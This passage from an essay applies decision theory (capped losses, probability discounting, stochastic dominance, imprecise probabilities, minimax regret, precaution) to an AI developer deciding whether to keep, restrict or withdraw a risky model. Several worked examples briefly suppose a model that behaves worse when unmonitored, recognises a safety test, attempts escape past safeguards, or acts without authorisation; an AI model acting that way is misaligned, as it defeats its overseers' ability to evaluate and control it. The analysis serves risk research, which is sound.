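A better reply is to raise the cap and change the formula. The developer could count losses in full up to $80 quadrillion, the value of everyone now alive, and ignore any excess. The developer would then no longer favour a 50% chance of extinction over 10 million certain deaths. An anonymous threat with a 1-in-10²⁰ chance of being real would add less than a tenth of a cent to the expected loss, however large the threatened loss. The main drawback is that future generations would add nothing to the loss from extinction. Anyone who thinks they matter would have to raise the cap, which would again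 let very small probabilities affect the decision.

### Treating small probabilities as zero

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the St Petersburg game, suggested treating very unlikely cases as impossible. The naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, his estimate of the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people usually ignore that risk.

The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 as the threshold below which to ignore a probability. This was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's. More recently, Monton proposed about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of a fair coin landing tails 50 times in a row, though he thinks reasonable people may choose different thresholds. Kosonen, who reports these figures, calls the approach probability discounting.

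Each of the three thresholds leads to a different choice in the $80 quadrillion case.

| Threshold | Keep | Restrict | Withdraw | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | Nothing | $50 million | $500 million | Keep |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | $800 billion | $50 million | $500 million | Restrict |
| Monton, about 1 in 2 quadrillion | $800 billion | $160 billion | $500 million | Withdraw |

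With Condorcet's threshold, restricting the model looks almost perfect because the remaining risk of 2 in a million counts as zero. If the threshold were below 2 in a million, that risk would add $160 billion to the expected loss from restricting.

A very low threshold leaves much of the original problem unsolved. If losses have no limit, a developer using Monton's threshold would still accept any certain loss to avoid a 1-in-a-quadrillion chance of a sufficiently large one. That seems hardly more reasonable than accepting such a loss to avoid a chance just below the threshold.

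### Small risks that add up

Under Buffon's threshold, a developer's decision can depend on how far ahead it plans, even when the risk per quarter is the same. A quarterly risk of 1 in 100,000 is below the threshold, so a developer who reviews the decision every quarter would always keep the model. Over forty quarters, the total risk is about 4 in 10,000, which is above the threshold, so a developer making a single ten-year plan would have to count it. That developer would restrict the model for the whole period, because the restricted model's risk adds up to only 8 in 100,000. With a fifteen-year plan, even the restricted model's risk would exceed the threshold, so the developer would withdraw the model.

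The same thing happens when a risk is spread across people. Kosonen imagines someone firing into the air at a crowded celebration. Each person enjoys a moment of excitement and has a negligible chance of being hit, so the shot seems good for everyone, but the bullet will probably hit somebody. In *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, she accepts that discounting for each individual can give a different answer from discounting for the population. If an AI product gave each of eight billion people an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of death, Buffon's rule would let everyone ignore their own risk, but about 80,000 people would die.

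Monton and another defender of discounting, Nicholas Smith, reply that people should assess similar choices together. The developer would then add up the risk from all forty quarters before applying the threshold. But the developer would need to know how long it will keep running the model and which other choices to include.

Other people may also make some of those choices. Kosonen imagines an asteroid that many defence systems could try to stop, each with a tiny chance of success. If every operator ignores that chance, the asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth. If they assess their efforts together, they should all try. But an operator with the only system should still do nothing, even though its chance of success is the same. An AI developer that reasoned this way might restrict its model only because rivals were running similar ones, even if it had no influence over them.

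Dividing outcomes finely enough can also make every probability negligible. Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large number *N*. If *N* is 20,000, the average prize is about $10,000, but each prize has a probability below Buffon's threshold. Ignoring them all would leave no prizes from which to calculate the game's value. Pruss considers ignoring possibilities only until their total probability reaches the threshold, but points out that this does not determine which ones to ignore.

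### Attempts to repair the rule

One fix is to group outcomes that are equally good or bad, so that describing them in more detail does not make their probabilities small enough to ignore. Even then, ignoring small probabilities can violate dominance, the principle that an option is better if it turns out at least as well in every case and better in some.

The simplest rule, which drops every outcome below the threshold, treats a tiny chance of winning $1 million as no better than nothing. Using the dropped outcomes to break ties solves that problem, but Kosonen gives another example in which the threshold is 3%:

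| Option | Probability 49% | Probability 1% | Probability 1% | Probability 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Option B is the same as option A except that it pays more in one case. Both have less than a 3% chance of paying $100, so the rule drops that prize and scales up the remaining probabilities. A is then worth about $5.05 and B exactly $5, so the rule favours A, the worse option.

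The rule could instead ignore unlikely events, such as a machine picking a particular number, regardless of the prize. Suppose the machine picks a number from 1 to 100 and the threshold is 2%. Option A pays $1,000 on 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise. Option B always pays $10. Option C pays $1,000 on 1 and $1 otherwise.

When the options are A and B, the numbers 1 and 2 form a single event with a probability of 2%, so A is worth $20 and beats B. B beats C because C does better only in an event with a negligible 1% probability. But C beats A, because C's prizes differ between 1 and 2, which splits them into two negligible events, so the preferences form a cycle. B is best when all three options are available, but removing C makes A better than B.

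Kosonen finds that more careful versions, which ignore the extreme ends of the whole range of outcomes, avoid these violations of dominance. One such version caps the loss at the largest amount that the developer has a non-negligible chance of reaching or exceeding.

This version can give a finite expected loss even when a catastrophe's average loss is infinite, but the better option can depend on the threshold. Suppose the loss in the deployment example is at least $1 trillion and has a tail exponent of 1. With a threshold of 1 in a billion, the expected loss is about $102 million for keeping the model and $67 million for restricting it, so restricting is better. With a threshold of 1 in a million, the expected losses are about $33 million and $53 million, so keeping is better.

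Even these versions violate independence, the principle that if one option is better than another, it stays better when both are combined with the same chance of a third outcome. Kosonen compares getting nothing with a coin toss that either wins $1 or loses $1 million. Getting nothing is clearly better. Now suppose there is a 98% chance of receiving $1 and a 2% chance of facing one of those two options. The coin toss then carries only a 1% chance of losing $1 million. If the threshold is 2%, the rule ignores that loss and ranks the coin toss higher, however large the loss is.

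This creates a money pump. Someone who has the coin toss as part of the mixture knows that they will exchange it for nothing if they reach it. That exchange looks like a mistake to them now, so they pay a small fee to prevent it, even though they could have kept the gamble for free.

An AI developer using Buffon's threshold could make a worse mistake by paying to prevent itself from responding to a warning. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious warning next month, after which keeping the model would carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Without a warning, the model is safe. Today the probability of catastrophe is therefore 1 in a million, which the developer ignores. After a warning, the developer would no longer ignore the risk and would withdraw the model at a cost of $500 million. Because it ignores the risk today, it sees that possible withdrawal only as an expected cost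 of $500,000, and would pay up to that amount to make sure it could not respond to the warning.

The developer could avoid paying by sticking to a plan made in advance, but that plan would be to ignore the warning. Kosonen thinks that combining such fixed plans with discounting small probabilities leads to unacceptable results. Ignoring only what someone *knows* will not happen does not help either, because new evidence can undo that knowledge and cause the same kind of reversal.

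*A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any procedure for choosing which small probabilities to ignore must either produce fanatical choices or lead to cyclic preferences. Unbounded utility is also open to a money pump, as the St Petersburg ticket showed, but that pump needs a game with infinite expected value, while the developer's problem needs only an ordinary warning.

### Tarsney's alternative

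Tarsney proposes that people may choose any option unless another one stochastically dominates it, meaning that the other option is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some levels. This rule uses neither a cap on losses nor a fixed probability threshold.

On its own, this rule requires very little. Like the standard axioms, it allows someone to take the 1% chance of saving 1,001 lives, because only that option offers any chance of saving so many. But Tarsney argues that people who care about the total value of the world are always uncertain about how much value it contains regardless of their choice. Adding this background uncertainty to both options makes the rule much stricter.

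Suppose a gamble has an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. For any target level of total value, the gamble helps if it succeeds when the rest of the world falls short of the target by no more than two lives, and hurts if it fails when the rest of the world exceeds the target by less than one life. If the probabilities of different amounts of value in the rest of the world are spread out smoothly enough, the first case is more likely than the second for every target, so the gamble dominates doing nothing.

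Tarsney works out how strict the rule becomes if someone is 95% sure the background value lies within a range equivalent to 1,000 lives. He considers a gamble that has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance *p* of saving some lives, and otherwise has no effect.

| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Expected value favours the gamble if *p* is above | Dominance requires the gamble if *p* is above |
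|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% |

The probability above which the gamble is required is nearly the same under both rules for the modest gamble. For the long shot, it is about twelve times higher under dominance than under the other rule. Between 0.025% and 0.30%, dominance permits either taking the long shot or refusing it.

As the possible gain grows, expected value requires people to accept ever smaller probabilities, but dominance does not. A long shot at a vast gain raises the probability of reaching any given level of value by at most the long shot's own probability, while giving up a sure benefit lowers the probability of reaching some levels by a fixed amount. For a choice between saving one life for certain and a long shot, Tarsney estimates the probability below which people may refuse the long shot as very roughly one divided by the width of the background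 uncertainty, measured in lives. He suggests that this width is at least a billion lives, so people may refuse long shots with a probability well below 1 in a billion, even with 10⁵² future lives at stake.

The developer can use the same method if it counts $10 million as one life. Suppose the middle half of its background uncertainty spans a billion lives, with the same double-exponential shape that Tarsney uses. Restricting the model costs the equivalent of five lives. If everyone's life is at stake, the developer must therefore restrict the model, on grounds of dominance, when doing so cuts the probability of extinction by more than about 1 in 140 million. The restriction in the deployment example cuts it by 8 in a million, well above that threshold. Withdrawing the model also dominates restricting it, so the developer must withdraw it.

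If the original risk were 1 in 10⁴⁰, the developer could keep the model even if extinction would prevent 10⁵⁰ future lives, but minimizing expected loss would require withdrawing it, as the developer's calculation with Bostrom's estimate showed.

### What the result depends on

The critical probability depends on how wide the background uncertainty is, and a billion lives is only Tarsney's conservative minimum. If the width were 10²⁰ lives, the developer would have to restrict the model even to reduce the risk by about 7 in 10²⁰. Tarsney accepts that a developer with very wide uncertainty about the universe would have to act on some extremely small probabilities, because he thinks the case for avoiding dominated options is much stronger than intuitions about long shots.

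The background probability must also not fall too steeply between one level of value and the next, however extreme those levels are. A bell curve fails this test because it falls more and more steeply away from its centre. Tarsney defends heavier tails partly by pointing out that nobody knows an upper limit on the size of the universe. One prior that cosmologists use for its volume has a tail exponent of only 2/3. He also argues that giving any credence at all to a heavy-tailed distribution makes the combined distribution heavy-tailed.

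Tarsney uses an example to explain why uncertainty about life in distant galaxies could affect a decision such as what a developer should do with its model. Methuselah, the only conscious being in his universe, can have either 100 more happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Now suppose a magic box will later add or subtract a random and possibly very large number of happy years. The gamble then gives Methuselah a better chance of reaching any given total, so he has a clear reason to take it. Tarsney argues that uncertainty about distant lives works in the same way for someone who cares about total well-being.

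This argument requires that the value of the developer's choice adds to the background value and is statistically independent of it, and that the developer gives some weight to the total value of the world. If the universe is infinite, it may already contain infinite amounts of good and bad, and philosophers have not agreed on how to compare such worlds. Tarsney acknowledges that extending his result to infinite worlds depends on solving this problem.

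Even when all these conditions hold, the rule often allows more than one option. If the risk is small enough, one developer could withdraw its model and another could keep an identical one available without either acting irrationally. A regulator setting a single standard for both would need some other reason for choosing it.

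## Deciding with a range of probabilities

Capping losses and ignoring small probabilities both require the developer to supply a probability. With no record of AI catastrophes, the developer may be able to justify only a range. An imprecise probability represents belief by a set or range of probabilities instead of a single number.

Suppose the developer in the deployment example is sure only that the quarterly probability of catastrophe from keeping the model is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000. The restriction still removes four-fifths of the risk, wherever the true probability lies in that range.

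### What a single number leaves out

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But many of the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which makes sense only if blue is more likely than red. In both cases they choose the bet whose odds they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains that a range can represent this attitude. The probability of red is exactly 1/3, while the probability of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

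Some experiments find this pattern less often than Ellsberg's followers expected, and people who show it may just suspect that whoever offers the bet has an advantage. The statistician Peter Walley gave a reason for using ranges that does not depend on how people bet. He argued that the less evidence there is, the less determinate a belief should be. A coin that has landed heads in about 500 of 1,000 tosses and a coin that nobody has tossed might both get a probability of 1/2, but only the first probability is based on evidence.

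If the developer spreads its belief evenly over the range to get a neutral single number, the result depends on how it writes the probability. Spreading belief evenly over the probability itself gives an average probability of about 1 in 20,000. Writing the probability as "1 in *N*" and spreading belief evenly over *N* gives about 1 in 1.4 million. With $10 trillion at stake, the developer should restrict the model in the first case and keep it in the second, although it has no more evidence for one way of writing the probability than the other.

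Defenders of single probabilities can reply that they represent thin evidence by how far a probability would move if new evidence arrived. One coin toss hardly matters after a thousand but matters a good deal after none. This explains why testing a poorly understood model is worthwhile, but it gives the developer no reason to be more cautious before the test. *Climate Change Assessments*, by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, quotes the philosopher John Broome on climate policy. He accepts that firm probabilities are lacking and still advises governments to do their best with expected value. Following his advice at least produces a decision, while people who use ranges need another rule to reach one.

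### Where a range comes from

Formally, the range is a set of probability functions, each compatible with the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion and update it in the usual way as evidence arrives. In the deployment example, the members disagree only about the probability of catastrophe if the developer keeps the model.

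Such a range can come from disagreement among experts or from incomplete data. Suppose a developer monitors 90% of a model's conversations and finds misconduct in 1% of those. The true rate across all conversations is at least 0.9%, if none of the unmonitored ones involve misconduct, and at most 10.9%, if all of them do. Monitoring more conversations narrows this range only if the unmonitored share falls. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) sets out the general method. An analyst can get a single figure by assuming that the missing cases resemble the observed ones, but that assumption is false if the model behaves worse when it is not monitored.

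Ranges also arise when analysts know the probabilities of two events but not how the events are related. If two safeguards each fail in 1 of 1,000 escape attempts and their failures are independent, both will fail in 1 of a million attempts. If analysts don't assume independence, the chance that both fail could be anything from zero to 1 in 1,000.

### Rules for choosing

With $10 trillion at stake, the options have these expected losses at the two ends of the range:

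| Option | If the probability is 1 in 10 million | If it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Restrict | $50.2 million | $250 million |
| Withdraw | $500 million | $500 million |

Keeping the model is best below 1 in 160,000 and restricting it is best above that, so members of the committee disagree.

**Worst-case expected loss.** Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out this rule in 1989. Writing EL(*a*, *p*) for the expected loss of option *a* at probability *p*, the developer picks the option with the lowest value of

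> max over *p* of EL(*a*, *p*)

The worst cases are $1 billion, $250 million and $500 million, so the developer restricts the model. Bradley and colleagues consider the rule arguably too cautious, because it uses only the worst end of the range. Here the developer would make the same choice if it were certain that the probability was 1 in 10,000.

**The Hurwicz mixture.** A less pessimistic rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives weight *w* to the worst case and the rest to the best case:

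> *w* × max over *p* of EL(*a*, *p*) + (1 − *w*) × min over *p* of EL(*a*, *p*)

At a weight of 5%, keeping the model scores $51 million and restricting it scores $60 million, so the developer keeps it. At 10%, the scores are $101 million and $70 million, so the developer restricts it. The decision changes at a weight of about 6%. The developer never chooses withdrawal, because even the worst case for restricting the model is better. The weight expresses an attitude to uncertainty, so testing the model can't show whether the weight should be 5% or 10%.

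**Minimax regret.** Leonard Savage discussed this rule in 1951, and Manski recommends it as one reasonable way to choose without a credible single probability. Regret is an option's shortfall from the best available choice. The developer picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

> max over *p* of [EL(*a*, *p*) − min over *b* of EL(*b*, *p*)]

If the probability is 1 in 10,000, keeping the model costs $750 million more than restricting it. If the probability is 1 in 10 million, restricting the model costs $49.2 million more than keeping it, and withdrawing it costs $499 million more than keeping it. These are the maximum regrets for the three options, and the developer restricts the model because that option has the smallest.

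Manski shows that when a planner can divide a population between two treatments, this rule often leads to using both. If the developer could restrict any share of the model's use, with cost and risk changing in proportion, it would restrict 94% under this rule, and the maximum regret would fall slightly to $46.2 million. This calculation assumes that dangerous uses would not move to the unrestricted 6%, but they probably would.

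If a developer picks the option with the lowest maximum regret, an option it doesn't pick can still change its decision. Suppose the upper end of the range is 1 in 2,160. If a regulator has already ruled out unrestricted service, the maximum regret is $476 million for restricting the model and $450 million for withdrawing it, so the developer withdraws it. If unrestricted service is allowed, the maximum regret from withdrawing rises to $499 million, because the developer might have saved more by keeping the model unrestricted. The developer then restricts the model, since unrestricted service has by far the highest maximum regret.

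The answer also depends on applying the rule to possible probabilities rather than final outcomes. If the two possibilities were "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", keeping or restricting the model could each turn out nearly $10 trillion worse than withdrawing it, while withdrawing it could be at most $500 million worse than keeping it. The developer would then have to withdraw the model no matter how unlikely the catastrophe was.

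**E-admissibility.** The philosopher Isaac Levi allowed any option that has the lowest expected loss for at least one probability in the set. Keeping and restricting the model both pass. Withdrawing it fails, because it is best only at probabilities above about 1 in 4,400, which are outside the set. Levi added further conditions that depend on the decision-maker's values. For example, a developer that used the worst case to break the tie would restrict the model.

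**Maximality**, the more permissive test that Walley favoured, excludes an option only if some single alternative has a lower expected loss at every probability in the set. In the deployment example, it excludes only withdrawal, as E-admissibility does, because restricting is better at every probability in the range. The two tests give different results if the restriction removes just 8% of the risk. Restricting is then never the best option, so E-admissibility excludes it. But maximality allows it, because restricting is better than withdrawing at the low end of the range and better than keeping at the high end.

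**Smooth ambiguity.** Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a rule in 2005 that puts weights on the probabilities themselves:

> Σ *wᵢ* × φ(EL(*a*, *pᵢ*))

If φ leaves each expected loss unchanged, this is ordinary expected loss. If φ curves upwards, uncertainty about the probability counts against an option. Suppose the developer gives 95% weight to a probability of 1 in 10 million and 5% to a probability of 1 in 10,000. Under ordinary expected loss, the developer keeps the model, because keeping it has an expected loss of $51 million and restricting it has one of $60 million. If φ squares each expected loss, keeping the model is as bad as a known expected loss of $224 million and restricting it is as bad as one of $74 million, so the developer restricts it. But a developer that could not justify a single probability now has to justify a weight for every probability,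 as well as the shape of φ.

### When everyone's life is at stake

With the loss raised to $80 quadrillion, the committee agrees:

| Option | If the probability is 1 in 10 million | If it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | $8 billion | $8 trillion |
| Restrict | $1.65 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| Withdraw | $500 million | $500 million |

Withdrawing the model is best at every probability in the range, so all six rules choose it. The thousandfold range of probabilities matters little here because the loss has grown eight thousandfold. Imprecision alone therefore does not stop vast losses from dominating a decision.

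If the developer also thought the probability might be zero, E-admissibility and maximality would allow all three options and so give no guidance. The worst-case rule and minimax regret would still lead to withdrawal. They would lead to restricting instead only if the *upper* end of the range were below about 1 in 36 million for the worst-case rule and 1 in 17 million for minimax regret. As the possible loss grows, those limits shrink towards zero, as they do for a developer with a single probability.

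Uncertainty about what withdrawal achieves matters more. Suppose that withdrawing the model would shift between none and half of the danger to a rival, and that a restricted model would keep its users. Withdrawal could then have an expected loss of $4 trillion, compared with at most $1.6 trillion for restriction. Both the worst-case rule and minimax regret now favour restriction, while E-admissibility allows either restriction or withdrawal. The developer would learn more from studying where its customers would go than from narrowing the range of probabilities for catastrophe.

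### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person never has imprecise probabilities. He imagines someone who puts the chance of rain tomorrow between 10% and 80% and is about to receive two offers, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

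Bets A and B each have a positive expected value at some probabilities in the range and a negative one at others. Permissive rules such as Levi's and Walley's therefore allow the person to refuse each bet, and so to refuse both. But accepting both yields $5 whatever the weather. Elga thinks it is plainly irrational to refuse both when the person knows in advance that both will be offered.

A developer could lose money this way. Suppose the $50 million restriction requires $10 million for monitoring equipment in January and $40 million to put it into operation in February. In January, E-admissibility allows the developer to start on the restriction. In February, with no new evidence, it allows the developer to stop, because at the low end of the range the remaining $40 million isn't worth paying. The developer would then have spent $10 million and still be running an unrestricted model, which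 is worse than never having started, whatever the true probability.

One way to decide with a range of probabilities is to act on its midpoint. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of using a range, since evidence too vague to support a probability of exactly 45% is also too vague to require someone to bet as if the probability were 45%.

Elga thought his argument also defeated the worst-case rule, but he withdrew that claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. A person who follows the rule and looks ahead will see that accepting bet A leads them to accept bet B too, because B then removes the risk of losing on A. They also see that refusing A leads them to refuse B and gain nothing, so they accept both.

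Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also defend the permissive rules, arguing that Elga's assumptions about rational choice over time are too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the same difficulty arises whenever someone cannot rank two goods, yet few people conclude that all goods must be comparable. These replies may well defend imprecise belief successfully, but a developer still needs to avoid paying for half a restriction. The simplest remedy is to choose a complete plan and depart from it only when new evidence arrives.

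### When evidence widens the range

New evidence usually narrows uncertainty, but it can also turn a precise probability into a wide range, which philosophers call dilation. In an example by Roger White, someone writes a statement you know nothing about on one side of a fair coin and its opposite on the other, with the true one on the heads side. You can't tell which side is heads. Before the toss, your probability of heads is 1/2. If the coin lands with the statement facing up, it has landed heads if and only if the statement is true, so your probability of heads is now as uncertain as the statement, anywhere from 0 to 1. The same happens if the opposite faces up.

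An AI test can have this effect when nobody knows how often it catches dangerous models. The developer in the earlier example gave its model a 10% chance of being dangerous and used a test that flags 10% of fairly safe models. Because a dangerous model might recognise the test, the share of dangerous models it catches could be anything from 0 to 80%. The developer's 10% therefore becomes a range of 2% to 11% after a pass, or 0 to 47% after a warning.

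With $6 trillion at stake, the worst-case rule then gives the developer a reason to avoid the test. Before the test, keeping the model has an expected loss of $60 million and restricting it $62 million, so the developer prefers to keep it. After a warning, the top of the range is high enough to justify restricting the model. After a pass, the top of the range is 11%, which is slightly higher than before and also just high enough to justify restricting it. Since the developer knows it will restrict the model whatever the test shows, it would pay up to $2 million to avoid taking the test. Elga notes in his errata that the worst-case rule can require people to pay to avoid relevant information. With a single probability, free information never makes an ordinary expected-loss decision worse in expectation.

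Defenders reply that dilation reflects a real disagreement about what the evidence means. People who agree about the coin but hold different views of the statement would come to disagree about heads after the toss, without any of them reasoning badly. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine whether a different updating rule, or a limit on which sets of probabilities are reasonable, could avoid or reduce the problem. The reply is persuasive about belief, but it does not make the $2 million payment look any wiser. A developer in this position would do better to find out how often dangerous models recognise the test.

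A range can also be too wide to learn from. If the developer starts with a chance of danger anywhere from 0 to 100%, no ordinary test result will narrow it, because evidence doesn't change a probability of exactly 0 or 100%. If the range starts at 1% to 90%, a pass on a test known to catch 80% of dangerous models changes it to roughly 0.2% to 67%. Walley accepted that a developer can't learn from a starting point of complete ignorance and recommended a slightly narrower range, which requires the developer to choose its endpoints.

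### The edges of the range

Choosing an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 can be as arbitrary as choosing a single probability. The table keeps the lower limit at 1 in 10 million and the loss at $10 trillion.

| Upper limit | Worst-case expected loss | Minimax regret | Options that E-admissibility allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 1 in 100,000 | Restrict | Keep | Keep or restrict |
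| 1 in 10,000 | Restrict | Restrict | Keep or restrict |
| 1 in 3,000 | Withdraw | Restrict | All three |
| 1 in 1,000 | Withdraw | Withdraw | All three |

A developer that wants to keep its model can get that result by narrowing the range of probabilities, and a critic can get the opposite result by widening it. Including every probability that the evidence does not strictly rule out would avoid the appearance of choosing the range, but Bradley and colleagues point out that these ranges are often so wide that they lead to excessive caution.

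Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, proposes letting the stakes determine how wide a range of probabilities to use. He describes an urn with a million balls, each red or blue. A governor knows for certain that at most 10,000 are red, and advisers who have not counted the balls estimate that at most ten are. One bet wins $10,000 on blue and loses $1 million on red. If the advisers are right, its expected value is at least $9,989.90. A larger bet on the same urn wins $10 million on blue and loses $1 billion on red. Hill thinks it reasonable for the governor to accept the small bet on the advisers' word but use only the certain limit of 10,000 red balls to judge the large one, whose expected value could then be as low as minus $100,000.

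Neither ordinary expected loss nor the worst-case rule with a fixed range allows this combination, because multiplying every amount by a thousand doesn't change how either rule ranks the options. Hill replaces the single range with a series of nested ranges, and the decision-maker has more confidence in the wider ones. A "cautiousness coefficient" sets how much confidence a decision requires, given its stakes. The decision-maker then finds the range that meets this requirement and applies a rule such as worst-case expected loss to it.

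Suppose the developer's best estimate is 1 in 500,000, but it is highly confident only in the full range, which extends up to 1 in 10,000. A smaller company has the same probabilities but faces a loss of $10 billion, and restricting its model costs $50,000. It might rely on the best estimate and keep its model, with an expected loss of $20,000 compared with $54,000 for restricting. With $10 trillion at stake, the developer would use the full range and restrict its model.

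Bradley and colleagues apply Hill's idea to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which attaches confidence levels to many of its probability ranges. In its fifth assessment, the IPCC had medium confidence that doubling carbon dioxide had at most a 10% chance of eventually causing more than 6°C of warming. A planner with little at stake could rely on that limit, but one whose decision required high confidence would have to allow for a larger chance. The IPCC ranks its confidence levels, which is all this method needs, but it doesn't supply the numerical weights that the smooth ambiguity model needs.

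The same group made a related proposal to make the IPCC's confidence language more systematic, which a critic has since advised against. *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2025) answers the criticism and defends the use of confidence judgements in decisions. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill, 2018) argues that Hill's approach fares better than other prominent alternatives to single probabilities.

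Stakes-sensitive ranges give the developer a reason to use a wide range for catastrophes, but no method for setting its limits. Hill illustrates his method with a nuclear component whose failure probability has a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 5 in 10,000 and a 99% interval of 0.5 to 6.5 in 10,000. Those intervals come from data, but a developer estimating the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened has to use judgment to set both the ranges and the confidence they deserve.

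Hill's rule also gives vast losses more weight, because a larger possible loss both raises the expected loss at each probability and brings higher probabilities into the range. Suppose $80 quadrillion is at stake and the developer's best estimate of the risk is 1 in a billion. On that estimate alone, it should restrict the model. If stakes of that size require a range reaching up to 1 in 10 million, then under the worst-case rule it should withdraw the model.

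### Climate policy and AI

Climate economists have made the most practical use of minimax regret. Their models disagree about fundamentals, as *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes. Weitzman, for example, found the losses in a standard model implausibly low at high temperatures, so he proposed a damage formula in which 6°C of warming destroys half of economic output.

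Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, combined published assumptions about population, the economy, the climate and damage into 100 models. They found the best emissions policy for each model and tested every policy in all 100. Within each model they averaged over the uncertain quantities that had probabilities, and they used regret only to handle uncertainty about which model was right. The policy with the smallest maximum regret eliminated net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. The policy chosen by giving every model equal probability did so nearly thirty years later.

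The difference arises because cutting emissions too slowly can be much worse than cutting them too fast. The average regret from emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much was four times that from emitting the same amount too little, and the maximum regret was about fifteen times as large. In the deployment example, the maximum regret is also much larger for keeping the model ($750 million) than for restricting it ($49.2 million).

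The climate result depends on which models are in the set, just as a decision based on a range of probabilities depends on the edges of the range. The largest regrets come from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, an effect that economists dispute. But the finding does not rest entirely on the single worst case, because the winning policy still reached zero in 2050 when Rennels and colleagues ranked policies by average regret across the models instead. Their policies never adjust to new information, so the study cannot measure how much a government would gain by starting cautiously and revising its plan later.

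It is unclear whether anyone has applied these rules to releasing or withdrawing an AI model. Dominitz and Manski (2025) apply the same theory to AI in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, but they ask whether AI systems will handle missing data better than people do. An analysis like the climate study would need a set of competing models of how an AI system could cause a catastrophe, each detailed enough to give an expected loss for keeping, restricting and withdrawing the system. Manski's framework also requires the decision-maker to list every possibility in advance, so overlooking a way the system could cause a catastrophe would leave the range too narrow.

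## Precaution, robust strategies and fixed risk limits

A developer that cannot defend even a range of probabilities can use a decision rule that does not require calculating expected loss. It could guard against the worst outcome, look for an option that works acceptably in most possible futures, or refuse to exceed a fixed level of risk.

### The precautionary principle

Under most versions of the precautionary principle, governments should act aggressively against an extreme threat even if nobody knows how likely it is. Phillips-Robins explains that this idea is appealing because policymakers may discover too late that their models were unreliable, so it seems better to build in a margin of safety.

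The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a broad version of the precautionary principle would forbid every option, including doing nothing. Banning a new medicine protects people from its side effects but leaves them with the disease, and both could be serious threats of unknown size. A usable version has to specify when precaution takes priority.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed one, using John Rawls's conditions for choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome:

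- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the possible outcomes.
- The decision-maker cares little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the decision-maker cannot accept.

Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic.

If the possible catastrophe is human extinction, the deployment example seems to meet these conditions. Withdrawing the model costs $500 million, about six cents for each person alive, while keeping or restricting it could end in everyone's death, so the developer should withdraw it. If the worst outcome were a $1 trillion cyberattack from which the world would recover, the example would probably not meet the third condition, and the developer would need another rule.

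Once a threat counts as realistic, Gardiner's rule ignores how likely it is, whereas minimising worst-case expected loss still uses the top of a range of probabilities. The rule's results therefore depend heavily on which threats count as realistic. After a misalignment finding, the developer has some evidence of a real threat, because the model has already done things that nobody authorised, but an anonymous message threatening disaster has no such support. For threats between these two, the developer has to judge roughly how likely they are and set a minimum probability, much as Buffon and Condorcet did.

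Sunstein has also defended a narrower principle for catastrophic harm. Under it, regulators should take special measures even when they cannot reliably estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but they should consider the cost and whether cheaper measures would work. In the deployment example, this supports restricting the model, which removes four-fifths of the risk for a tenth of the cost of withdrawal. The principle doesn't settle whether removing the last fifth is worth another $450 million.

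Sunstein also wants regulators to check whether a precaution creates catastrophic risks of its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, raises this concern about halting AI development. He calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones. Anthropic would lose a great deal from a halt, but Amodei does argue that developers should slow down.

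Suppose withdrawing the model would remove a defence, creating a 3-in-a-million chance of an equally large catastrophe, while restricting the model would keep that defence. All three options now have the same worst outcome, so a rule that compares only worst outcomes cannot choose between them. Yet restricting the model is better than withdrawing it, because it costs less and leaves a 2-in-a-million chance of catastrophe.

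### The case for cost-benefit analysis

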